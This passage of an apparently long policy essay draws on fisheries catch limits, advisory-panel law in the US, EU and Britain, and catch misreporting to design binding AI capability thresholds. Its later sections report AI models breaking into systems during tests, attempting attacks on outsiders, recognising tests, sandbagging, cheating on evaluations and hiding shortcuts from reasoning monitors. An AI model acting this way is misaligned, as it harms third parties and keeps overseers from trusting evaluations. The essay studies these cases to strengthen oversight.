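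The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit agreed in *Lofstad v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that the council members were principal officers because no one could override their vetoes, yet the President had not nominated them and the Senate had not confirmed them. The court struck out the vetoes and left the council with an advisory role, but did not dissolve it or cancel the catch limits. One judge dissented, arguing that the real power lay in issuing regulations, which only the Secretary can do. The Department of Justice (2025) decided not to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

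Two more appeals courts have since reached the same conclusion about the vetoes. In the Fifth Circuit's *Arnesen v. Lutnick* (2026), the government compared them to another law that occasionally requires state governors to consent to a federal decision. The judges did not think it mattered how often a council used its veto. An AI panel that expected to block one model in ten years would probably still count as powerful.

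The most recent of these cases, the Eleventh Circuit's *Russo v. Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2026), came after *Slaughter*. The court left in place a rule that had cut catch limits for gag grouper by about 86%, because the council had only proposed the rule and the Secretary had adopted it. It also declined to rewrite the members' protections against dismissal, and reasoned that giving advice is not executive power at all. This is the best available support for giving an advisory panel secure members. (The First Circuit would have dismissed such a case earlier, because the vetoes had played no part in the rule that harmed the fishermen.)

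The fishermen in these cases did not challenge the scientific committees' ceiling on catches, but the decisions make that ceiling look weaker as a model for AI. It binds a council, and judges now regard the council's own proposals as advice that the Secretary may reject or revise. If the ceiling also bound the Secretary, it would closely resemble the vetoes that the courts refused to enforce. Courts might likewise refuse to enforce a law that let AI scientists cap what the responsible cabinet secretary could approve.

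Congress might try to narrow the secretary's override, for instance by allowing it only when the scientists had made an error, but that would also be risky. In *Lofstad*, the fishermen argued that the Secretary could reject a council's plan only if it conflicted with a law. The Third Circuit avoided the constitutional question by accepting the government's view that she could reject a plan for any reason. Procedural conditions seem safer. The Secretary already has to explain why she disapproves of a council's plan, so Congress could probably require an override to have published reasons and an expiry date.

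### Handing the decision to a private body

Congress also cannot avoid these limits by giving the decision to a private institute. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set working conditions for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a government commission approved or changed them.

The Court applied much the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided the same day as *Braidwood*. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to estimate how much telephone companies must pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. Six justices accepted this arrangement because the commission decides the amount.

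Horse racing shows how to repair such a law. Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport, and in 2022 the Fifth Circuit ruled against the scheme because the FTC could not change the rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and in 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking part of the scheme. Private AI testers could likewise run evaluations and propose a threshold, as long as a government agency could reject or rewrite their proposal.

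### Replacing the vaccine committee

An official who can replace a panel's members may never need to overrule it. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine. The committee also votes on which vaccines a federal programme buys for about half of American children.

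On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, and two days later he named eight replacements. Kennedy said the old committee had too many conflicts of interest and only replacing every member could restore public trust. His department also pointed out that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. The members' overlapping four-year terms should have prevented one government from choosing the whole committee, but they did not, because the secretary could end every term at once.

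In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the long-standing advice that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. The following month the CDC changed the childhood vaccination schedule to resemble Denmark's. Techdirt, a strongly critical outlet, found no sign that even the new committee had asked for that change.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge halted the changes to the committee and the schedule (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). The judge found that Kennedy had probably broken the law on how agencies make decisions. The order may not last, because the government appealed and one appeals judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

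Kennedy's department could already reject the old committee's recommendations, but only by publicly overruling its scientists. By replacing the members, Kennedy could get recommendations he preferred, issued in the committee's name.

The lawsuit suggests a partial defence that doesn't depend on restricting dismissal. A law could list the expertise that a panel must contain, require a public process for choosing members, and keep existing limits in force until enough qualified members had joined. A secretary could still fire everyone, but would gain little by doing it quickly. Congress should also set a minimum number of meetings, because a panel can't issue a new grade without meeting. Within two weeks of winning the *Braidwood* case, Kennedy postponed the preventive-services task force's next meeting.

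### Discretion in the European Union and Britain

EU law on delegating power starts from a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap, and an Italian company, Meroni, challenged its bill. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if courts can check their use against objective criteria. The institution may not delegate a discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy, because that would move responsibility to a body to which the treaty had not given it.

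The Court applied this *Meroni* doctrine to a modern EU agency in 2014, in case C-270/12. The European Securities and Markets Authority had the power to ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Britain argued that the agency had far too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because the agency could act only if:

- there was a threat to the markets or to financial stability that crossed borders; and
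- national regulators had not dealt with it adequately.

The agency also had to consult other bodies, consider whether a ban would do disproportionate harm, and review any ban at least every three months. Its bans bound private firms directly, and the European Commission did not have to approve each one. EU law permits more than American law here, as long as the legislation defines the expert body's task narrowly.

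Broader choices need political approval. The Single Resolution Board, an agency that deals with failing banks, drew up a plan for winding up a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. In June 2024 the Court held that the plan had legal effect only because the Commission had endorsed it, as such plans involve considerable discretion. The Commission has 24 hours to endorse or object to a plan, so political approval doesn't have to be slow.

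The AI Act's scientific panel doesn't test these limits, because it can only advise and send alerts. EU legislators could probably let the panel, or an agency built around it, certify that a model had reached a capability defined in the law. This would resemble the short-selling power if the law also specified the consequence, made the finding temporary and let the developer challenge it in court. Deciding how much risk Europeans should accept is policymaking, so the Commission or the legislature would have to do it. Applying a threshold with vague terms such as "meaningful help" would be somewhere between certification and policymaking, although the short-selling rules also required some judgement about what counts as a threat.

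The panel's members are less secure than they could be. The Act forbids them to take instructions and makes them declare their interests publicly. But the Commission selects them for two-year renewable terms, so a member who wants to stay has a reason not to annoy it. EU law contains a stronger model. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss the European Data Protection Supervisor, who polices the EU institutions' use of personal data.

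Britain has no equivalent of either the *Slaughter* rule or the *Meroni* doctrine. Parliament could give a panel final authority over AI thresholds and forbid ministers to dismiss its members without cause, and courts would hold ministers to the statute. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee is a useful precedent. The Bank can remove an outside member only on limited grounds, such as long absence or unfitness, and only with the Chancellor's consent. The Treasury can override the committee by order in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. But a government with a majority can repeal any of these protections with an ordinary Act. The AI Security Institute has even less protection because it has no statute of its own.

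### Which protections each jurisdiction allows

| Protection | United States (federal) | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Open, but weak if an official can dismiss members early | Open | Open |
| Removal only for cause | Probably open for advisers; doubtful for reviewable limits; closed for final ones | Open | Open |
| Nomination by outside bodies | Open for a department head's appointments; doubtful if it ties the President's hands | Open | Open |
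| Conflict-of-interest rules | Open | Open | Open |
| Secure funding | Open | Open, within the EU budget or through fees | Open |

Outside nomination is probably the most useful of these for an American panel, because it limits whom an official can appoint after dismissing someone. The Secretary chooses 11 of the 17 voting members of the Gulf of Mexico's fishery council from lists that state governors supply. An AI law could give scientific academies a similar role. But the more names the law requires on a list, the easier it is for a secretary to find a sympathetic nominee.

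Conflict-of-interest rules are legally safe everywhere, but their details matter for AI because many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them. American criminal law bars federal employees, including part-time advisers, from working on matters that affect their own finances. Officials can waive the rule for an advisory committee member if they need that person's expertise badly enough. An AI law should state which interests disqualify a member and let an ethics office outside the department decide individual cases. Otherwise, a secretary could grant waivers to friendly members and remove others by alleging conflicts.

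An agency can have a legal right to funding and still not receive it. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve instead of relying on annual votes in Congress. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to request the next instalment. If the law required AI developers to pay the panel directly under a set formula, officials would have less room to interrupt its funding, but the panel would then need protection from depending on the companies it limits.

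## Protecting the measurements from gaming

A panel whose members have secure posts and which controls its own budget can still set the wrong limit if somebody distorts the numbers it works from, and binding limits make this more likely. In fisheries, binding limits give fishermen a reason to press scientists for a higher number and captains a reason to hide part of the catch. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which is that a statistic tends to become less reliable once people use it to control something.

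People can game a measurement in four main ways:

- They can supply false data, for example by recording cod as haddock.
- They can supply true data from an unrepresentative sample, such as trips on which the crew behaved well because an inspector was aboard.
- They can choose the method of analysis that gives the answer they want.
- They can redefine the threshold so that the same result no longer crosses it.

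Only the first is clearly fraud. The others are often legal, and people may do them without meaning to mislead anyone, so a law against lying would leave much of the problem in place.

### False catch reports

Carlos Rafael owned one of the largest fishing businesses in New England. According to a Justice Department statement quoted in Fishermen's Voice's *Codfather Case Studied by Law Enforcement*, he misreported about 782,812 pounds of fish (355 tonnes) between 2012 and January 2016. His boats landed cod and other species with tight quotas, and he reported them to the government as haddock or another species with a generous quota. Officials can normally compare what a boat reports landing with what a dealer reports buying, but Rafael owned both the boats and the dealer. Federal agents posed as organised criminals who wanted to buy the business and recorded hours of him explaining the scheme.

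The under-reporting of southern bluefin tuna was far larger. Most of the catch goes to Japan, where much of it passes through public auctions. In 2006 an independent panel compared the amount sold there with the catch that fishing countries had reported. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) put the gap at about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005. From 1990 the unreported catch exceeded Japan's reported catch, and in some years it was more than twice as large.

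Countries introduced catch limits in 1985, but the limits did not restrict Japan's longline boats until 1989. Market figures imply little or no unreported catch before then, which is consistent with boats underreporting only once they had a reason to.

The market figures also have problems. Some tuna passes through two markets and is counted twice, while supermarkets buy other tuna directly, bypassing the auctions. The panel couldn't agree on the details and gave two sets of estimates. It is also uncertain whose boats caught the missing fish, although the international commission that manages the stock cut Japan's limit by about half, and people in the Japanese industry have acknowledged unreported catches.

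One warning came in December 1996, when a surveillance flight found at least 50 longline boats, 40 of them Japanese, in an area that Japan had closed to fishing. In the late 1990s the commission's scientists received an analysis of the market statistics, but it was withdrawn because of doubts about the statistics' reliability. The scientists couldn't agree on how much unreported catch to assume in the assessments. Polacheck (2012), in *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna*, argues that bodies like the commission need to change the burden of proof. (IUU stands for illegal, unreported and unregulated.) An AI panel could avoid a similar deadlock if its rules specified what to assume while suspicious data are being investigated.

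### How a false catch distorts an assessment

Scientists can estimate the size of a fish population from how much it shrinks when boats remove a known amount. Suppose a survey shows that a stock has fallen by 20% after boats report catching 1,000 tonnes. If we ignore births and natural deaths, the stock must have started at 5,000 tonnes. If the boats really caught 2,000 tonnes, it started at 10,000.

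So under-reporting can make a stock look smaller than it is. This may do no harm if the boats always under-report by the same proportion. Scientists in the example would think that 4,000 tonnes remained and might recommend a catch of 10%, or 400 tonnes. The boats would again catch twice what they reported, or 800 tonnes, which is 10% of the 8,000 tonnes actually there.

But people start lying when limits tighten and stop when inspectors arrive, so the errors don't cancel. Many assessments also use the catch rate as an index of abundance, assuming that boats catch more per hook when there are more fish. Suppose boats catch four tuna per thousand hooks and report two. If new inspections force them to report honestly, the recorded catch rate doubles even if the number of fish hasn't changed. A scientist who didn't know about the earlier lying could conclude that the stock had doubled and recommend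 a much larger catch.

The damage to the southern bluefin data depended on where the hidden fish came from. If boats had caught them all on unreported trips, the reported trips would still give an accurate catch rate, and scientists could add the missing tonnes to the total. But if the fish came from reported trips, the catch rate was wrong as well as the total. The commission's scientists thought it most realistic that between 25% and 75% of the hidden catch came from reported fishing by the main fleet. They had planned to use that fleet's catch rate in their new formula for setting limits.

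False labels also distort population estimates for other species. Recording a southern bluefin as a bigeye tuna makes bigeye look more plentiful than they are, and Rafael's false reports could have done the same for haddock. In a statement to the court that sentenced him, the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF, 2017), an environmental group, argued that everyone in the affected fisheries was a victim because misreporting skews the assessments used to set future catch limits.

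These errors can stay hidden for years because their effects can have innocent explanations and may take time to appear. If a stock shrinks faster than reported catches suggest, the cause could be underreporting, but it could also be warmer water or poor survival among young fish. Southern bluefin live a long time, so the loss of young fish may not show up in the breeding population for years. Market records also lag behind the fishing, since dealers can keep tuna frozen for several years. The large unreported catches began around 1990, and the commission didn't establish their size until 2006.

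The Soviet Union hid its illegal whaling for even longer. According to *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, it reported killing 185,778 whales over 40 years in the Antarctic but actually killed at least 338,336, so about 45% of the catch was missing from the international statistics. The gap was smaller in the North Pacific, where it reported 169,638 whales out of at least 190,183. But Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell found in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* that officials had falsified the figures for 8 of the 12 species hunted. They over-reported some species to hide illegal catches of others, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed much of the fraud.

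The truth came out in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Former Soviet biologists had secretly kept copies of the real records, according to NOAA Fisheries, and researchers were still using such material to correct the statistics decades later.

### Boats with observers aboard

Many fisheries place observers on some boats to record what the crew catches and what it throws back. Even accurate records can give a misleading picture of the whole fleet. *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data* distinguishes two reasons: crews may fish differently when an observer is aboard (an observer effect), or the programme may cover some parts of the fleet more than others (a deployment effect).

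Captains of Alaskan groundfish boats once had reason to produce both effects. Within limits, they could choose when and where to carry an observer. *The frequency and quantity of Alaskan groundfish catcher-vessel landings* explains that officials estimated the unwanted catch on unobserved trips by applying the rate from observed ones, then deducted the result from the fleet's quota. An observed trip with little unwanted catch therefore lowered the estimate for unobserved trips too.

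A hypothetical fishing fleet shows how large the error can be. The fleet makes 100 trips, keeps 10 tonnes of fish on each, and carries an observer on 25 of them. Crews throw away 50 kilograms of cod for every tonne of fish they keep when an observer is aboard, and 150 kilograms when there is none. Officials who apply the observed rate to every trip will estimate that the fleet discarded 50 tonnes of cod, when it actually discarded 125. If they double the number of observed trips to 50, the true figure falls to 100 tonnes but the estimate stays at 50. Adding observers reduces discards, but the estimate remains too low until nearly every trip has one.

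In New England, the council's analysts concluded that fishing trips with an observer aboard were not representative of trips without one. Holland, Kerr and colleagues (2019) reviewed their four analyses for the council's scientific committee. *Observer effect on fisher bycatch reports in the New Zealand ling* (Burns and Kerr, 2008) compared captains' reports with and without an observer aboard in that longline fishery and found that misreporting of unwanted catch was common.

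Observers also failed to expose the missing southern bluefin. Catch rates in the captains' logbooks were, if anything, slightly higher than the observers' figures, and almost every Japanese boat in New Zealand waters carried an observer in the later years. The observers may well have been right about the trips they saw, but at most 36% of the fleet's available fishing days fell within the official season, which left plenty of time to fish elsewhere. Reported fishing also rose sharply after 1989 in a neighbouring area that was never closed, where boats could have caught southern bluefin and recorded them as bigeye.

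### Choosing the method or the definition

After the 1996 surveillance flight, the commission's scientists agreed that nobody really knew how much southern bluefin tuna the boats were catching. Polacheck and other Australian scientists then ran assessments that allowed for unreported catches, while Japanese scientists used only the official figures. Each side could defend its method without falsifying anything, and the two countries were competing for shares of the same limited catch.

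Redefining a standard is easier to notice but not always easier to judge, because scientists sometimes have good reason to do it. A useful test is whether they proposed the change before they knew which stocks it would help.

### How AI developers can shape a result

An AI developer, which holds the model and runs most of the tests, has more control over its evidence than a fishing fleet does.

There seems to be no public case of a leading developer inventing the result of a dangerous-capability test, but honest records can still have gaps. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. It had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found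 in August while assembling files for METR, the outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company had wanted to find these incidents, but it discovered the gap only because an outsider had asked for the files.

Developers can also skew the results by testing an early version of a model and releasing a later one, giving testers only a few days, or running many tests and publishing only a few. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about two standard deviations above the average. A company that wanted to stay below a binding capability threshold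 could likewise test many versions and report only the lowest score.

The choice of method matters most in elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. Testers can give the model tools, better instructions, more attempts or extra training on similar tasks. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements of this kind they studied raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase. The number of attempts alone can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on one attempt, it will solve about 10% of the tasks. With ten independent attempts at each, it will solve about 65%. If the threshold were 50%, the same model would be well under it with one attempt per task and over it with ten.

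Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer key may look more capable than it is, so it is reasonable to exclude successes that came from cheating. But somebody has to decide which successes those are, and a company would benefit from a broad definition of cheating because it would lower its model's score.

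Companies have redefined thresholds as well. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its framework and allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic made a similar change when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

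Since then, newer models haven't always been more likely to say that they might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% to 36.3% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 12.7% to 17.1% for a preview of the newer Claude Opus 4.5. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures may underestimate how often the models did so.

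In July 2026, during a security test run by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project run by someone unconnected to the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published that October, reports that nobody was harmed. Researchers there then built 100 simulated scenarios to compare how often eight models would attempt something similar. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

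Some of this apparently dramatic improvement may be real. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which examines conduct rather than skill, in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at noticing when someone was checking. A panel that certified them on these results could be making the same mistake as an official who judges a whole fleet by its observed trips.

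The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret for a different reason. It attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it described its tool results as fabricated. A company could argue that the model attacked only because it had identified the scenario as fake. The institute's researchers recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of failure. This seems right, since Mythos 5 had also reasoned that its target was simulated when the target was a real person.

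A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a safety organisation, let models read a document indicating that high arithmetic scores would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. In 2025 the AI Security Institute led an exercise in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify those models, but couldn't do so reliably. Further training did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding any, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

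These experiments show that models can underperform on purpose when they have a reason to or are trained to. They don't show that any released model has hidden a dangerous ability from its developer, although successful concealment would be hard to detect. The AI Security Institute has warned that its sabotage tests could miss a sophisticated model that acts only when it is confident of success. Developers now consider this problem in their assessments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

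### When a warning sign becomes a target

Advanced models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence about what they are doing. Plans to cheat often appear in it. Penalising models for writing such plans is tempting, and Google has measured the possible effects.

Google examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning as well as its work. The penalty for taking shortcuts therefore also penalized the model for mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't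 see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

Someone who monitored only the model's words would have reported a large improvement while its conduct got worse. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, 11 of which were silent, there were 126 by the end. Of those, 46 were silent, about four times as many as at the start. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

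If a binding limit blocked any model that discussed cheating in its written reasoning, developers would have a strong reason to train models not to discuss it. A panel might do better to treat such reasoning as grounds for further investigation and base the limit on what the model does. Some alarming statements would then carry no automatic penalty, which may be hard to explain to the public.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

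| Kind of gaming | Countermeasures | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data | Independent surveys and records, penalties, whistleblower protection | Public testing staff; access to company secrets | Some frauds leave no second record to compare |
| Unrepresentative samples | Full monitoring, evaluators inside companies, unannounced tests | Constant access; realistic test settings | Models may still recognise the test |
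| Choice of method | Methods fixed before the results are known; the panel repeats key tests | Computing power and time | A fixed method soon goes out of date |
| Redefinition | Publish results under the old and new definitions; apply changes only to later models | Outdated thresholds last longer | Little help if the old definition was vague |

An independent survey is the best protection against false catch reports. A research vessel can sample places that scientists choose, whereas fishermen go where they expect to find fish. New England Fishery Management Council (2019) notes that commercial catch rates may therefore not follow the trend in a stock, and that the region's groundfish assessments don't use them as an index of abundance. However, total catches still go into the assessments, so a good survey couldn't have made Rafael's false reports harmless. Surveys are also expensive, especially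 for tuna that cross whole oceans, which is why scientists relied on Japanese logbooks.

The AI equivalent is a public body that tests the model itself. It needs access to the same version the company uses, enough computing power, and staff who can elicit a model's abilities as well as the developer can. It might also check bills for computing power or electricity, which could reveal a training run that a company had left out of its reports. The best evidence of the missing tuna came from Japanese auction sales records, which were not created to police fishing either. Such records are hard to interpret, as the tuna panel's two estimates show, but a company would have trouble falsifying both its own records and its suppliers'.

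Monitoring every trip removes the difference between observed and unobserved trips. Officials from NOAA and the Coast Guard used the Rafael case to argue for more oversight of New England's groundfish boats, as Saving Seafood (2019) reported. The council considered cameras and dockside inspections in *Amendment 23 to the Northeast Multispecies Fishery Management Plan* (2020), and eventually adopted a target of monitoring every trip for as long as federal funding allowed.

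An observer's presence isn't enough to prevent gaming. Soviet whaling fleets usually had national inspectors aboard, who mostly helped them meet their production targets and ignored the illegal catches. Foreign observers came later, but Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes crews distracting them with vodka at fake celebrations. Some Japanese observers recorded three illegally small whales as two larger ones, at a time when the Soviet Union was supplying Japan with whale meat. Honest observers can also be mistreated. NOAA (2020) lists a case in which the agency charged a first mate with sexually harassing one.

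Evaluators inside AI companies would face milder versions of these problems, because they depend on their hosts for access and may hope to work for them later. The panel could pay them, rotate them between companies, and make obstructing them an offence. They would be most useful if they could see every test a company runs, including abandoned ones, because selective publication would then be much harder. But there can be far too many transcripts for people to read. In Anthropic's search, a first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, and the company used Claude to review those. An outside evaluator would probably also need AI to do most of the reading, and should prefer a model from a different developer.

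Unannounced tests have to surprise both the company and the model. The company is fairly easy to surprise if the law lets a panel test any model in use, at any time, through an ordinary customer account. Surprising the model is harder. The AI Security Institute has found that models are less likely to suspect a test in more realistic settings, but these take a lot of work to build. Realism can also be dangerous. The most convincing test of hacking would use the real internet, and the incidents of July 2026 show what can happen when a model being tested has access to it. A panel could instead compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work. If it behaved noticeably worse at work, the tests would be unrepresentative. This comparison would require access to customers' data, with strict rules to protect their privacy.

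Penalties need to be large enough to deter violators who might not be caught. In one 2021 case, a seafood processor exceeded its cap on Pacific cod by 24,849 pounds (25.9%) and settled for $18,428, or about 74 cents per excess pound, according to NOAA's *Four Month Report for May August 2021*. If officials caught one such overrun in four, the expected penalty would be less than 19 cents a pound, which some companies might accept as a cost of doing business.

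Rafael's punishment was much harsher. He went to prison for 46 months on charges that included tax evasion and cash smuggling. NOAA Fisheries' *Details of the Settlement of the Government's Civil Case Against Carlos Rafael* also lists a civil penalty of $3,010,633, about $3.85 for each misreported pound, and an order to sell his federal fishing permits and boats. The government sanctioned 17 of his former captains as well. But The Maritime Executive reported that NOAA hurt other fishermen when it shut down the whole group of boats that shared a quota with Rafael. A panel that punished an AI company by withdrawing a widely used model would likewise hurt customers who had done nothing wrong.

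Existing AI penalties vary widely. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which would be up to $600 million for the same company.

Whistleblowers can reveal what no test would find, such as a decision to stop testing once the scores began to rise. American fisheries law offers informants a reward of at least 20% of the penalty or $20,000, whichever is less. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Protecting whistleblowers costs less than running a survey fleet or a testing laboratory, but the panel has to investigate mistaken reports too, and a company can often guess who spoke when only a few people knew. Employees may also stay silent because they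 own shares worth far more than any reward. The Soviet biologists, who had no protection, hid the true records until the government they had worked for was gone and the whales had already been killed.

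## Adapting the fisheries rule to AI capability limits

A catch limit is easier to set than a limit on AI. Fisheries scientists measure catches in tonnes, understand roughly how fishing shrinks a stock, and get new data every year. If they allow too much fishing, the stock can often recover. AI fails some of these conditions and only partly meets others, so a legislature copying the American rule would have to change it.

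| Condition | Fisheries | Frontier AI | Change to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed quantity | Yes | Tests can rank models but can't measure the gaps between them | Define the limit by named tests |
| Theory linking the quantity to harm | Yes, with errors | Fairly good for hacking, weak for biology | Bind more tightly where the link is strong |
| Repeated feedback | Yes | On abilities, but not on catastrophes | Publish forecasts and score them |
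| Reversible errors | Usually | Only while the developer controls the model | Set a stricter limit for publishing a model's weights |
| Slow change | Usually | No | Test before release and set expiry dates |
| Many similar cases | Hundreds of stocks | A few dozen models | Start with a large allowance for error |
| Jurisdiction over all who matter | In national waters | No | Seek agreements abroad, and plan for rivals who don't join |

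### An agreed quantity

People who disagree about the size of a cod stock still measure it in tonnes. The closest equivalent for AI is probably the time horizon, which METR estimates for leading models. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

These estimates have become less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the software tasks would have taken a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time, so the tests could hardly distinguish it from a much stronger model. METR (2026) had revised its set of tasks in January and acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity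 it was estimating. A change like that could move a model across a binding limit, so the law would have to specify which version of the tests counts.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. If one student scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a similar problem in results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

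This is a bigger problem for a buffer than for a threshold. To apply a threshold, a panel only needs to know whether a model is above the line, and Lewis accepts that test scores usually put models in roughly the right order. But a buffer depends on the distance between scores, and the same distance could mean a small difference in ability at one point on the scale and a large one at another, so a buffer set at "half the limit" has no clear meaning. A panel could avoid this by defining the limit and the buffer as specific tasks. If the limit were breaking into a hardened network without help, for example, the panel could require action when a model broke into a somewhat weaker one.

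### From capability to harm

Fisheries scientists have a theory that connects catch to harm. AI testers have something nearly as good for hacking, because the test closely resembles the harm. A model that breaks into a realistic test network could probably break into a similar real network, at least if nobody was defending it.

Biology is much harder. Leading models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory work, but making a dangerous virus also requires doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps with that. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory. The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All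 of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. AI may have helped with growing cells, which 68.8% of people with AI managed, compared with 55.3% of those without it. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

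The trial doesn't show that AI is harmless in biology. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more skilled users could do better. The last session was in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared the following February, Anthropic had replaced the Claude models that participants used.

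So a panel could treat a high score on written biology tests as a reason to require temporary safeguards and a trial with people, but not as enough reason to block a model. The trial would have to be larger or use easier tasks, and the panel would need the results in much less than six months. The panel also should not clear a model only because novices failed with an older one.

### Repeated feedback and reversible errors

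A fishery council finds out every year how much its boats landed, and later surveys show whether the stock grew or shrank. An AI panel could also get frequent feedback on its forecasts of model capabilities. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March that seemed far too low, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to Cotra's original forecast, but METR used new and harder tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. To learn from its forecasts, a panel needs to keep running some of its old tests alongside the new ones.

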